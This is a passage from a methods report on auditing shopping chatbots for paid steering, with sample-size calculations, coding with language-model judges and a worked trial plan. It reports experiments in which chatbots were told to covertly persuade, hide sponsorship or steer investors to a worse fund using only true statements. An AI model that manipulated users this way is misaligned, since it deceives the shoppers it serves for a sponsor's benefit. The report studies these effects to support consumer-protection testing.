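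An authority still needs some repeats to estimate the correlation. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) recommends using a pilot to set the number of runs at four times the variance between runs of a prompt divided by the variance between prompts. That many runs are needed to distinguish one prompt's result reliably from another's. With a correlation of 0.3, the number is 4 × 0.7/0.3, or about ten. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that pilots are usually too small to estimate the correlation precisely. It is therefore safer to plan for several plausible values.

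Żatuchin's company sells audits of this kind. The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew those numbers because the analysis code had replaced the real data with synthetic data. An authority should have someone outside the team recompute its results from the raw transcripts before the investigated company's experts do.

The design effect matters when the authority wants to generalise from its prompts to everything shoppers ask. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a system's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance across the wider range of similar ones. If the authority only has to show that the chatbot gives a false deadline in reply to one message, it can send that message 20 times and report the result.

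Testers should also state whether they are counting prompts or conversations, because the two can give very different impressions. Suppose the chatbot hides a payment at least once for 40 of the 50 prompts, but in only 60 of the 1,000 conversations. The rate is 80% by prompt and 6% by conversation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a safety test that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts but reported only that four prompts had produced a bad result. Readers can't work out from this how often a user would see one.

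Matched pairs recover some of the lost precision. If the chatbot often recommends the £449 machine in answers about noise, it does so in both versions of the test, and subtracting one from the other cancels this out. The simplest correct analysis calculates the difference for each prompt and treats those 50 differences as the data. If they average 20 percentage points with a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is 25/√50, or 3.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 27. Monaco and colleagues analysed their ranking experiment this way, basing their intervals on the 24 underlying questions rather than the 38,400 rankings they collected in the main experiment.

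### Coding the answers

| What to code | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Products | Every machine the chatbot names, to compare with the catalogue |
| Order | Each machine's position, and whether one is the main recommendation |
| Price | Whether the answer gives the price, and whether it is right |
| Praise | Favourable words about each machine, such as "solid" or "best" |
| Warnings | Any drawback the answer mentions, and for which machine |
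| Disclosure | Whether the answer or a label mentions payment, and where |
| Questions | What the chatbot asks before it recommends anything |

Coders should not know which condition an answer came from or which manufacturer pays. They can apply the same rules to every machine, and software can add the condition afterwards. A "sponsored" label would reveal the condition, so a different coder should record whether the answer discloses sponsorship.

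Wu and colleagues coded most of these features in a version of their test where the user asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of cases and Grok 4.1 in all of them. The researchers found no false statements about either flight. Because they had chosen the sponsors at random, an impartial assistant should have described the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time, but Grok 4.1 did so in about 95% of the answers that mentioned it. Averaged across the models, answers that brought up a sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time and its sponsorship 65% of the time. On a real site, a label beside the answer might disclose the sponsorship, so the tester has to record the whole screen.

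Developers have since replaced many of these models, and the rates may have changed. Still, GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when instructed in the system prompt to act only in the customer's interest. A retailer therefore can't show that its chatbot follows such an instruction just by producing a document that contains it.

Broader categories of dark pattern are less useful in a shopping case. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes DarkBench, a benchmark that found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. That figure includes flattery and claims to human feelings as well as favouring particular brands.

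### Using a language model as the coder

Coding thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many recent audits use a language model. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, the researchers first wrote coding rules and tested them by independently coding a sample and discussing their disagreements. They then coded a new sample, agreed on the correct codes, and compared the model's codes with these before letting it code the rest.

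Raw agreement can overstate how reliable coders' judgments are. When three of these researchers judged whether a message asked for buying advice, all three agreed 89.3% of the time. Yet their score on α, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.65. Nearly all the messages did ask for buying advice, so even careless coders would often have agreed. An authority should report both raw agreement and α.

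A study that uses software to classify chatbot answers needs to check for both false detections and missed cases. Monaco and colleagues checked 30 answers by hand and found that 96% of the brand names their model had extracted were correct, but this check does not measure how many names the model missed. The automated rules in *Who Gets Named* were right 96.9% of the time when they flagged an answer as naming a person, but they found only 61.7% of the cases in a comparison list.

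Coding errors that are equally common in both conditions make a difference look smaller. Suppose the chatbot praises the £449 machine in 25% of answers without the payment and 50% with it. A coder that catches 90% of the praise and wrongly reports praise in 10% of the other answers will report 30% and 50%, a difference of 20 percentage points instead of 25. Errors that are more common in one condition can create a difference where none exists, so people should check a random sample of answers from each condition.

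Asking the same model to code each answer ten times provides much less information than ten independent ratings would. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge ten times whether each answer to a reasoning question was correct. On the main set of questions, the ten ratings contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again.

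### Payment, reputation or sales copy

If the chatbot puts the £449 machine first in 70% of conversations, the retailer may reply, perhaps correctly, that the model favours a well-known brand. Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers from three AI search engines to Italian questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel. The engines mentioned and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Letting the engines search the web did not reduce the bias.

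Popular brands may be popular because they are good, so the researchers also changed the names on otherwise identical product pages. A page ranked 0.44 places higher out of five under its real brand and product name than under invented ones. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found a far stronger preference. It offered models one real brand and nine invented ones with the same specifications, and the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. The results probably differ because the page in the Italian study competed with four real brands. No brand had paid in either study.

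The manufacturer's sales copy is another possible explanation. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), adding claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" to product descriptions reduced the accuracy of models' recommendations by at least 18.5 percentage points. Monaco and colleagues found that rewriting a page without adding any facts made almost no difference. A tester should therefore keep the product descriptions the same in both conditions.

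*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that 41 models recommend, warns that a model can become "an unwitting sales representative for a particular manufacturer" whatever the cause. The user may be no better off if the cause is training instead of payment, but an authority that alleges paid steering has to distinguish the two. The best way to do this is to compare the chatbot with its neutral counterpart. If there is no neutral counterpart, the authority can check whether the chatbot recommends advertisers more often than equally well-known brands that do not advertise. This check should become easier in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, so the duty to keep a public archive of ads should apply to it from around the end of the year.

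### Simulated consumers

A simulated consumer is a language model that plays a shopper. Unlike a fixed script, it can respond to whatever the chatbot asks, and it can hold thousands of long conversations overnight, which makes it good at finding problems. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a simulation of more than 157,000 conversational turns that found safety failures associated with depression, addiction and suicide. But the number of failures in a simulation depends on how the researchers wrote the characters, so it does not measure how often real users encounter such failures.

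Using simulated consumers to predict what people will buy is much riskier. Simulated consumers don't bear the consequences of a bad purchase, and they may favor the same products as the chatbot because they were trained on similar text. If a simulated shopper always preferred a famous brand, as the models did in the 670 trials, a chatbot's promotion of that brand would look harmless because the shopper would have chosen it anyway.

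An authority can check whether simulated consumers behave like real ones by repeating an experiment already run with people, such as the book experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. The simulated shoppers should choose sponsored books about as often as people did in each condition. The authority's own unpublished results would make a better check, since the model may have been trained on published ones. A good match on books would not show that the simulation works for other products, such as washing machines, or for particular groups, such as customers over 70.

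The same experiment shows that a chatbot can give biased answers without changing most people's choices. The chatbot listed sponsored books first, a bias that scripted users would have detected at once. Yet only 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with about 20% expected by chance, so the biased order changed the choices of only about 7 people in every 100.

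## Trials in which people use a chatbot

Researchers have already run experiments much like the one an authority would need. Participants talk to a live chatbot and then make a choice, and the researchers compare their choices with those of people who used another version or no chatbot. In most of these trials, the researchers told the chatbot what to promote, so the results are evidence of whether chatbots can steer people and by how much, but not of whether companies' chatbots do so.

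### Position and persuasion

The experiment closest to shopping is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In January and February 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real books, a random fifth of which were sponsored, and chose one to receive afterwards. The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid out the price instead, but nobody knew this while choosing.

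One group used an ordinary search page with ten results, the first two of which were sponsored but not labelled as such. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored, and showed them in a row.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the debriefing |
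|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 points lower (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 points lower |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About 5 points lower |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning at the start | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 points lower |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About 5 points lower |

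Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. The group's detection score is the average over all its participants.

The share of people choosing sponsored books rose by 4.4 percentage points when the search page was replaced with a chatbot that listed those books first but was not told to persuade people. This rise could be chance, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 10, so they do not show that paid position in a chat is harmless. Telling the chatbot to persuade people added another 34 points, so a manufacturer would gain much more from buying the chatbot's wording than from buying the top position.

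Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but the share of participants who chose a sponsored book was still about 14 percentage points higher than with position alone. A retailer worried about complaints might well accept the smaller effect to keep the persuasion hidden.

The keep-or-cash choice described earlier also shows that most participants cared little about their book. In a pilot, nearly everyone preferred $2 to the book. In the experiment, most people initially chose $1 over the book, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. People who would give up their choice for a dollar may be easier to steer than people replacing a broken washing machine. On the other hand, the sponsored books were a random selection, whereas a real advertiser would promote books to people likely to want them. Salvi and colleagues think this targeting could make the persuasion even stronger.

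### When one option is strictly worse

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used two virtual index funds, one of which was always worse. This gave the experiment a correct choice, which a trial using novels lacks. The final sample was 3,700 people, including those who played advisers and banks.

Each investor decided how much of 100 units of income to put into a fund in each of six periods, and saw the two funds' fees only afterwards. Provider A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final balance, while provider B took 6 units and 3%. For someone paying in 100 units each time, B was better, because (100 − 6) × 0.97 is 91.18 and (100 − 2) × 0.91 is 89.18. For someone paying in 50, A was better, with 43.68 against B's 42.68. Both funds followed the same index, so the better one paid out more however the market moved.

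The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini and had access to the amount the investor was paying in. The researchers told it to promote either fund A or fund B, chosen at random, and did not tell the investor. Other investors took advice from a human adviser, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the adviser's assigned fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
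|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| A professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The neutrally presented chatbot raised that share by about 24 percentage points or cut it by about 29, depending on its instructions. The trial added a no-advice group to a reversal design, so the 53-point swing can be split into the gain and the loss.

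The 29-point figure probably understates the effect of the bad instruction, because it compares the chatbot with no advice rather than with a neutral chatbot. When the researchers separately asked the same model to identify the better fund, it was right 99% of the time, so a neutral chatbot would have recommended that fund to almost everyone. If investors had followed that advice as readily as they followed the chatbot told to promote the better fund, the effect of the instruction to promote the worse one would have been about 53 points. A bank that compared its chatbot only with no advice would then report little more than half of the effect.

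The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than ordinary participants playing advisers. Its lead over professionals was smaller, and it was less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional. The researchers randomised which fund an adviser promoted, but they ran the groups one after another in April and May 2026. This weakens the comparisons between advisers, because people with a chatbot took part on different days from people with a human adviser or none. The 53-point swing does not depend on those comparisons and is the most secure result.

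Greubel and colleagues doubt that financial literacy alone protects people. Fund B was better for investors who paid in at least 67 units. Among these investors, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did so when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted fund A. They scored higher on financial literacy than the rest, but they may also have been following a simple rule that happened to be right for them, such as picking the fund with the lower percentage fee. That rule was wrong for people who paid in less, and only 28.1% of them chose correctly without advice.

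Participants stood to lose very little by choosing the worse fund: less than 10 pence at the index's average growth, however much they had paid in. Someone investing her pension would have far more reason to check the fees. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can lead people to make worse choices, but an estimate of what a bank's customers have lost should not use the 29 points unadjusted.

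### Labels and disclosure

In the book experiment, 55.5% of people shown "Sponsored" labels and a warning chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of people shown neither. Salvi and colleagues describe this 5.7-point difference as not significant, but they chose group sizes that could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so the labels and warning may have helped somewhat. The two groups also took part about three weeks apart, in separate studies.

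A label is not a complete remedy. Even with the label, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 29 percentage points higher than with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. This fits the ACM's finding that a label on a real platform barely changed what customers bought.

In the fund experiment, some investors using the bank's chatbot were told that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. This disclosure made almost no difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose the better one with the disclosure and 34.4% without it. The disclosure did not identify which fund earned the bank its bonus, so suspicious investors could not tell which recommendation to discount. A notice that the bank earns more if the investor chooses a particular fund might work better, and an authority could test the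 two notices side by side. The difference also matters in UK law, which may require a trader to identify its specific commercial intent.

### Noticing and resisting

In their 2024 experiment with two novels, Werner and colleagues found that about 61% of participants noticed that the GPT-4 shopping assistant was trying to influence them. The assistant's promotion still significantly changed the choices of those who noticed, though it had a larger effect on those who did not.

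That comparison is not randomised. Someone who already preferred the other book would be more likely both to notice the sales talk and to resist it. Noticing may therefore protect people even less than the comparison suggests.

Far fewer people noticed bias in the larger book experiment. After talking to the chatbot that was openly trying to persuade them, 22.3% reported any bias, and they identified the favoured books with an average accuracy of 80.1%. The difference from the earlier result may be partly because favouritism is easier to spot between two books than in a conversation about a catalogue of thousands.

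The detection score was only 35.1% in the group that saw labels and had read a warning. It seems unlikely that two-thirds of this group missed the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored but did not connect this with the chatbot's arguments. The survey also asked about "bias", and participants may not have counted a promotion announced in advance as bias. An authority could avoid the ambiguity by asking separately whether the participant saw a label, knew that somebody had paid, and thought that payment had affected the advice.

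In August 2026, Poonsiriwong and colleagues published a test of whether warnings during a conversation help. They built AI Watchdog, a program that monitors a chat and shows a cartoon dog, which barks when the program detects a dark pattern. Their 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to use a dark pattern in ten of its 28 messages. After each of those ten, participants could choose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion.

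| Warning | Followed the chatbot's suggestion |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, plus a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Barking dog, which the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Barking dog, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable dog made a statistically significant difference. In one choice between two real hotels, the chatbot praised the one with the lower rating and higher price. Half of the group without warnings chose that hotel, compared with 13% of the group with the dismissable dog.

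Each group had only 30 people, so those hotel figures represent 15 people and 4 people. A test of a single choice in groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 36 percentage points or more, so several of the other warnings may also have worked. The gap between 53.7% and 63.0% is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the written reply weakened the warning.

It is also unclear whether the warnings helped people judge the messages better or just made them more suspicious in general. In the dismissable-dog group, the program raised about four alarms per person on the 18 messages that the researchers had not scripted to contain a dark pattern. That many alarms might lead people to reject good suggestions as well. Some of the scripted messages merely added a compliment to an ordinary suggestion, so following a suggestion was not always a mistake. A test of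 warnings for shoppers should measure how often people reject a product that would have suited them.

Participants could press a button to flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern, but 80% never flagged a message that was scripted to contain one. The dog warning that participants could dismiss changed their behavior without significantly increasing the number of messages they flagged. An authority that measured only whether people recognized dark patterns would have concluded that the warning had failed.

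### The sales talk in the transcripts

Salvi and colleagues also analysed how the chatbots had persuaded people. Two researchers read samples of conversations and agreed on 11 tactics, and three language models then coded the rest. The researchers counted a tactic only if all three models found it. The results closely matched the researchers' coding of a test sample.

The table covers the main tactics. The middle column compares sponsored books with the other books in the same conversation, for the chatbot that was openly told to persuade. The last column, estimated from all three persuasive versions, compares conversations where the chatbot used the tactic entirely in the sponsored books' favour with conversations where it treated all books alike.

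| Tactic | How much more often it favoured sponsored books | Associated change in the chance of choosing one |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | 96 points | Not significant |
| Linking the book to the reader's tastes | 65 points | 12 points higher |
| Plausible praise that the catalogue could not confirm | 43 points | Not significant |
| Citing the book's popularity | 33 points | Not significant |
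| False praise | 3 points | Not significant |
| Caveats and warnings about the other books | 55 points | 21 points higher |
| Flat descriptions of the other books | 42 points | 19 points higher |

Criticism or neglect of the other books predicted people's choices better than praise of the sponsored books did. This is partly because the chatbots praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, which left hardly any conversations without praise for comparison. The analysis could therefore have missed a large effect of praise. Criticism and neglect varied more between conversations, so the analysis could test whether people's choices varied with them.

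Even so, the 21 points are only an association. The researchers randomised whether the chatbot tried to persuade, but the model chose its tactics during the conversation. For example, if a reader says she has no idea what she wants, the chatbot can easily find fault with four of the five books, but she would have been easy to steer without the criticism too. To test whether criticism itself changes choices, researchers would have to forbid it in a random half of the conversations.

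The analysis still helps investigators decide what to look for. False praise was rare, so an investigator who searched the transcripts only for false statements would miss most of the persuasion. The length of each description is a simpler sign of persuasion. The openly persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another book in the same conversation, and the concealed version wrote 29 more. The chatbot with no sales instruction described both kinds of book at almost the same length and in almost the same style. Scripted users can collect such figures cheaply.

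Chatbots can steer people in short conversations. In the fund experiment, investors most often sent one message, and few sent more than three. The chatbot mentioned the funds' fees in 90.8% of its conversations. Each fund had one fee that was lower than the other's, so the chatbot could give a true reason for choosing either. A bank's chatbot could therefore steer a customer to the worse fund using only true statements.

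To explain why the chatbot beat human advisers, Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score the persuasiveness of each transcript from 1 to 9. The chatbot's advice averaged 6.22 and the humans' 4.73, and the scores accounted for much of the difference in success. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's advice, so the higher scores may only reflect a bias toward its own style. Human judges who did not know who wrote the advice would be a better test.

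### Differences between subjects and countries

The largest set of trials comes from Google DeepMind, where Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants first gave their view, then either exchanged at least five messages with one of the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro described earlier or read the one-sided cards. Afterwards, they gave their view again and could commit some of their bonus money.

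These percentages come from the counts in the paper. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially disagreed with the side the cards or chatbot promoted.

| Subject and measure | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulative techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
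| Investment: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbots changed what people thought or said they preferred much more than what they did with their money. The money measure differed significantly between the groups only in the investment studies, and there participants could put the bonus only into the plan they had just chosen, whether or not it matched the fund the chatbot had promoted. The 8-to-10-point increase therefore shows that talking to the chatbot made people more willing to invest, but not that they put more of their own money into the promoted fund. An authority that measures only stated preferences could greatly overestimate the effect on sales.

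The results also differed greatly by topic. The chatbots did best on investment and worst on health, where the version without manipulative techniques did no better than the cards, perhaps partly because those cards were so persuasive. An authority investigating a chatbot that sells insurance should not assume its effect will match one measured on vitamins or books.

Akbulut and colleagues add that results from one country may not apply in another, because outcomes in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. Their country comparisons combined people who used a chatbot with people who read cards, so they show that Indian participants changed their minds or committed money at different rates overall, but not whether the chatbot affected them differently. Testing that would require calculating the difference in outcomes between the chatbot and card groups in each country, then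 comparing those differences.

The study gives another reason for caution about simulated users. When language models played the participants, 64.5% of responses from the version told to manipulate contained a manipulative cue, compared with 22.3% from the other version. Both shares were more than twice as high as with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think simulated participants converse differently from real people, which changes how the chatbot responds.

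Those percentages depend on what a language model classified as manipulative. Its classifications matched those of experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but matched those of human raters on only 57.3% of a set of harder cases. A company could challenge many of the individual classifications, but would find it hard to dispute which fund a participant chose.

### A sales agent on live shops

A far larger experiment involved real customers. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, October 2026) reports a trial of a sales agent called Javo on 100 live websites between May and September, with 14.8 million visitors. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo. The paper reports no study registration, independent statistical review or outside ethics approval.

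The sites randomly gave visitors no agent, Javo, or a GPT-5.2 agent with the same chat window and tools as Javo. Twenty sites also had human sales staff. Compared with no agent, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Among people who used the chat, those given Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or leave their details than those given the GPT-5.2 agent. Javo's users were about as likely to do so as people who talked to the sites' own staff.

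Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Only 8% of visitors used either agent, yet revenue per visitor, including visitors who didn't use the chat, was reportedly 16.9% higher with Javo than with the rival. Tannenbaum had expected 1% to 4%. Unless Javo's customers also placed much larger orders, people who used the chat would have to account for almost four-fifths of all revenue. Under the paper's planning assumptions, they would make about 29% of purchases. Together, the two revenue results also imply that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced sales by roughly 6% compared with having no agent, which is possible but surprising.

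The paper also gives the permitted shortfall against human staff as 10% in one place and 7% in another. An appendix describes departures from a "registered plan", although the paper claims no registration. An authority shouldn't rely on the results without the raw data.

Both agents had the same window and greeting, so visitors decided whether to chat before either model had written anything. Of the visitors shown each agent, 8.07% chatted with one and 8.06% with the other. This allowed a fair comparison between the people who used each agent, without diluting the effect with the 92% who never opened the chat. An authority could copy this design to compare a deployed chatbot with its neutral counterpart, provided that the two looked the same until the shopper's first message.

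Higher revenue does not show that Javo steered customers, let alone harmed them. Javo may have sold more by answering questions that would otherwise have sent people elsewhere, and customers returned about 4% of orders with or without it. The trial did not test whether the agent pushed a product because somebody had paid to promote it.

Tannenbaum also cites two earlier field experiments. On a large cross-border shopping platform, a chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with having no chatbot. In a 2019 experiment on loan renewals, telling customers at the start that they were dealing with a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Both agents in the 2026 trial introduced themselves as AI, so if Javo did raise sales, customers may have become more willing to buy from a bot. Authorities should therefore be careful about using disclosure results that are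 several years old.

### Instructions written by researchers

Researchers wrote the sales instructions for the book experiment, so its 61.2% does not estimate how often shoppers buy promoted products after using a chatbot on the market. Researchers can try to imitate a real product more closely. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested how flattering chatbots affect decisions. One version had a system prompt designed to match the style of consumer products such as ChatGPT, and the researchers checked that it was about as sycophantic as those products. A second version differed only in being told to flatter more. An authority without access to a retailer's system prompt could imitate its chatbot in a similar way, but would have to check the products the imitation recommends as well as its tone. The retailer could still object that the authority had tested a different chatbot.

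It is also uncertain how much people act on a chatbot's advice when nobody has told it to sell. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a national trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed advice on health, careers or relationships after a twenty-minute conversation. Some of them might have done the same without the advice. By contrast, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that talking to ChatGPT-5.5 or to another person, rather than to nobody, did not change how much real money people chose to give to charity from a possible £97 prize. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People may also have firmer views about giving money away than about which of several thousand books to read.

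None of these trials compared a shopping chatbot already on the market with its neutral counterpart.

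## A worked plan for testing a shopping chatbot

The case in this plan and all its figures are invented. A shopping assistant compares offers from 40 online retailers. A user describes what she needs, the assistant recommends a few offers, and she orders from whichever retailer she likes. Eight of the retailers pay the assistant's owner. An authority has the contracts, and its scripted tests show that the assistant often recommends those eight first. The authority now wants to know whether the payments change where people buy.

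Retailers pay for promotion here, which makes harm easier to measure than when a manufacturer pays. Several of the 40 retailers sell exactly the same kettle. If the assistant sends a shopper to one that charges £34 when another charges £29, she pays £5 more for the same kettle, whatever her tastes.

### The hypothesis and the three arms

Before it collects any data, the authority writes into the protocol its hypothesis that people who use the assistant as deployed are more likely to order from a paying retailer than people who use its neutral counterpart. It randomly assigns each participant to one of three groups, or arms. One uses the assistant as deployed, one uses the neutral counterpart, and one uses the ordinary search page on the owner's website, which covers the same retailers.

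The test mainly compares the deployed assistant with the neutral counterpart. It also includes the search page because the owner will probably argue that people would have bought from the big paying retailers anyway. The search page shows its usual sponsored results, so if people make similar purchases with it and with the deployed assistant, both may be steering them.

The authority should check that the neutral counterpart's ranking ignores payments and that its questions are free of commercial instructions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* reports a simulation in which the software that recommended a product did not know which one was sponsored, and only the question to the simulated shopper changed. An instruction to ask about the sponsored product's advantage but not its rival's raised the share of sponsored choices by 30 percentage points compared with a neutral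 question. That instruction was deliberately extreme, so the figure does not predict what a real assistant would do.

### A purchase with real money

A lottery limits the cost of using real purchases in an experiment. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, used one with Amazon customers. Participants chose six everyday products, such as batteries and socks. The researchers picked one participant in three at random, bought one of that person's six products, and gave them the rest of a $50 budget as a gift card. Participants didn't know which choice would count, so they had a reason to make each one carefully. The chosen products cost about $21 on average, close to the $23 average of the participants' past orders.

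The authority adapts this method by recruiting people who use the assistant regularly and need a small household item, such as a kettle or an iron. Each has £60 to spend and orders one product. One participant in five receives the product and keeps the change in cash. With 5,100 participants, this costs about £61,000, plus about £25,000 if everyone also gets a £5 fee. The authority should test deliveries before recruiting anyone, because *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* discovered too late that it could not deliver its books.

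The primary outcome is whether the participant orders from one of the eight paying retailers. Anyone who leaves after assignment without ordering counts as a "no".

The authority measures harm as the overpayment, which is the total price of the order, including delivery, minus the lowest total price for the same product at any of the 40 retailers at that moment. It therefore has to save every retailer's total price at the time of each order. It should also record delivery times and return policies, because a shopper may sensibly pay £2 more to have a kettle the next day.

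Overpayment does not measure the loss if the assistant persuades someone to buy a more expensive kettle than she needs. As a second check, the authority tells the winning participants about the payments before placing their orders and lets them switch to any other offer. The number who switch gives some idea of how many regret their choice, and nobody ends up with a product she no longer wants.

The authority cannot reveal the trial's purpose at the start. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had told the panel company they were willing to take part in studies involving deception. The authority could do the same, subject to its ethics review.

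### How many people

For each arm, the authority needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here n is the number of people in the arm, p1 is the share of people using the neutral counterpart who order from a paying retailer, and p2 is the same share for the deployed assistant. The terms p1(1 − p1) and p2(1 − p2) are the variances of the two yes-or-no outcomes. They measure how much chance affects each result and are largest when the share is 50%. The bottom of the fraction is the square of the effect. The number 7.84 is the square of 2.8, which is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the simpler formula earlier.

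Suppose the neutral share is 20% and the authority wants to detect a rise to 25%. The variances are 0.16 and 0.1875, which add up to 0.3475. Dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives 139, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 1,090 people per arm. A 10-point effect would need only about 290, but a 2-point effect would need about 6,500. (The simpler formula puts the last figure at 6,300, because it uses the baseline variance for both groups.)

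The authority should plan for the smallest effect that would matter to it, which may be smaller than the effect it expects. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) chose their sample size this way in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study of personalised chatbots. They simulated 5,000 trials, allowing for tests of several outcomes, and settled on 380 people per group for at least 90% power. In the invented case, the assistant handles a million orders a month, so a 5-percentage-point effect would send 50,000 of them to a different kind of retailer. The authority decides it would act on an effect of that size.

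Even a pilot leaves the 20% baseline uncertain. If 40 of 200 pilot participants order from a paying retailer, the true share could easily be anywhere from 14% to 26%. Detecting a 5-point rise would take about 860 people per arm if the baseline is 14% and 1,270 if it is 26%.

Dropout increases the number further. If 10% of each arm leave and count as "no", the expected shares fall from 20% and 25% to 18% and 22.5%. The effect shrinks to 4.5 percentage points, and the formula gives about 1,250 people per arm. Dividing 1,090 by 0.9 gives only 1,211, which would be enough only if the authority excluded dropouts from the analysis.

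Comparing all three arms with each other takes three tests, each of which could produce a false alarm. If there were no real differences, the risk of at least one false alarm would be about 12% instead of 5%. A simple correction divides the 5% by three, which raises 1.96 to 2.39 and the multiplier from 7.84 to about 10.5.

| Plan for detecting a rise from 20% to 25% | Multiplier | People per arm | People in total |
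|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison, no dropout | 7.84 | 1,090 | 3,270 |
| One comparison, 10% dropout | 7.84 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| Three comparisons, no dropout | 10.5 | 1,460 | 4,380 |
| Three comparisons, 10% dropout | 10.5 | 1,670 | 5,010 |
| Three comparisons, 25% dropout | 10.5 | 2,090 | 6,270 |

A 10% dropout rate is realistic for a short trial, since the DeepMind researchers lost 9.75% of their participants between the first and fifth days. The authority expects both sides to quote all three comparisons, so it recruits 1,700 people per arm, or 5,100 in total. If it needed only the main comparison, it could leave out the search page and use two arms of 1,250.

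The trial will measure overpayment much less precisely than orders. If overpayments have a standard deviation of £7 and 1,530 people in each arm place an order, the trial can reliably detect a difference of about 71p between arms. If paying retailers charge £5 more for the same product, a 15-point steering effect costs the average participant 75p, which the trial should just detect. A 5-point effect costs 25p, which would take about 12,300 orders per arm to detect. The authority should do this calculation in advance, so that nobody later mistakes an imprecise estimate for evidence of no harm.

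### Every conversation is different

The treatment is the assistant, not a particular text, so the authority compares everyone it assigned to each arm, including people whose assistant never mentioned a paying retailer. If it analysed only the conversations that contained a sales pitch, it would lose the benefit of randomisation, because what participants say affects whether the assistant makes one.

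Each participant brings her own need and places one order, so 1,700 people provide 1,700 independent results. Variation between conversations therefore does not require the large correction that repeated scripted prompts do. Nieboer warns against contamination between treatments. Here, two people who share an account or a household could influence each other, so the authority accepts only one person per household.

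The authority decides to pay for more participants rather than ask each one to order three products. Three orders each would reduce the number of participants needed. If one person's orders have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, so three orders provide as much information as 3/1.6, or nearly two, independent ones. But by the third order, a participant may have guessed what the trial is about, and the assistant may have the first two orders in its memory.

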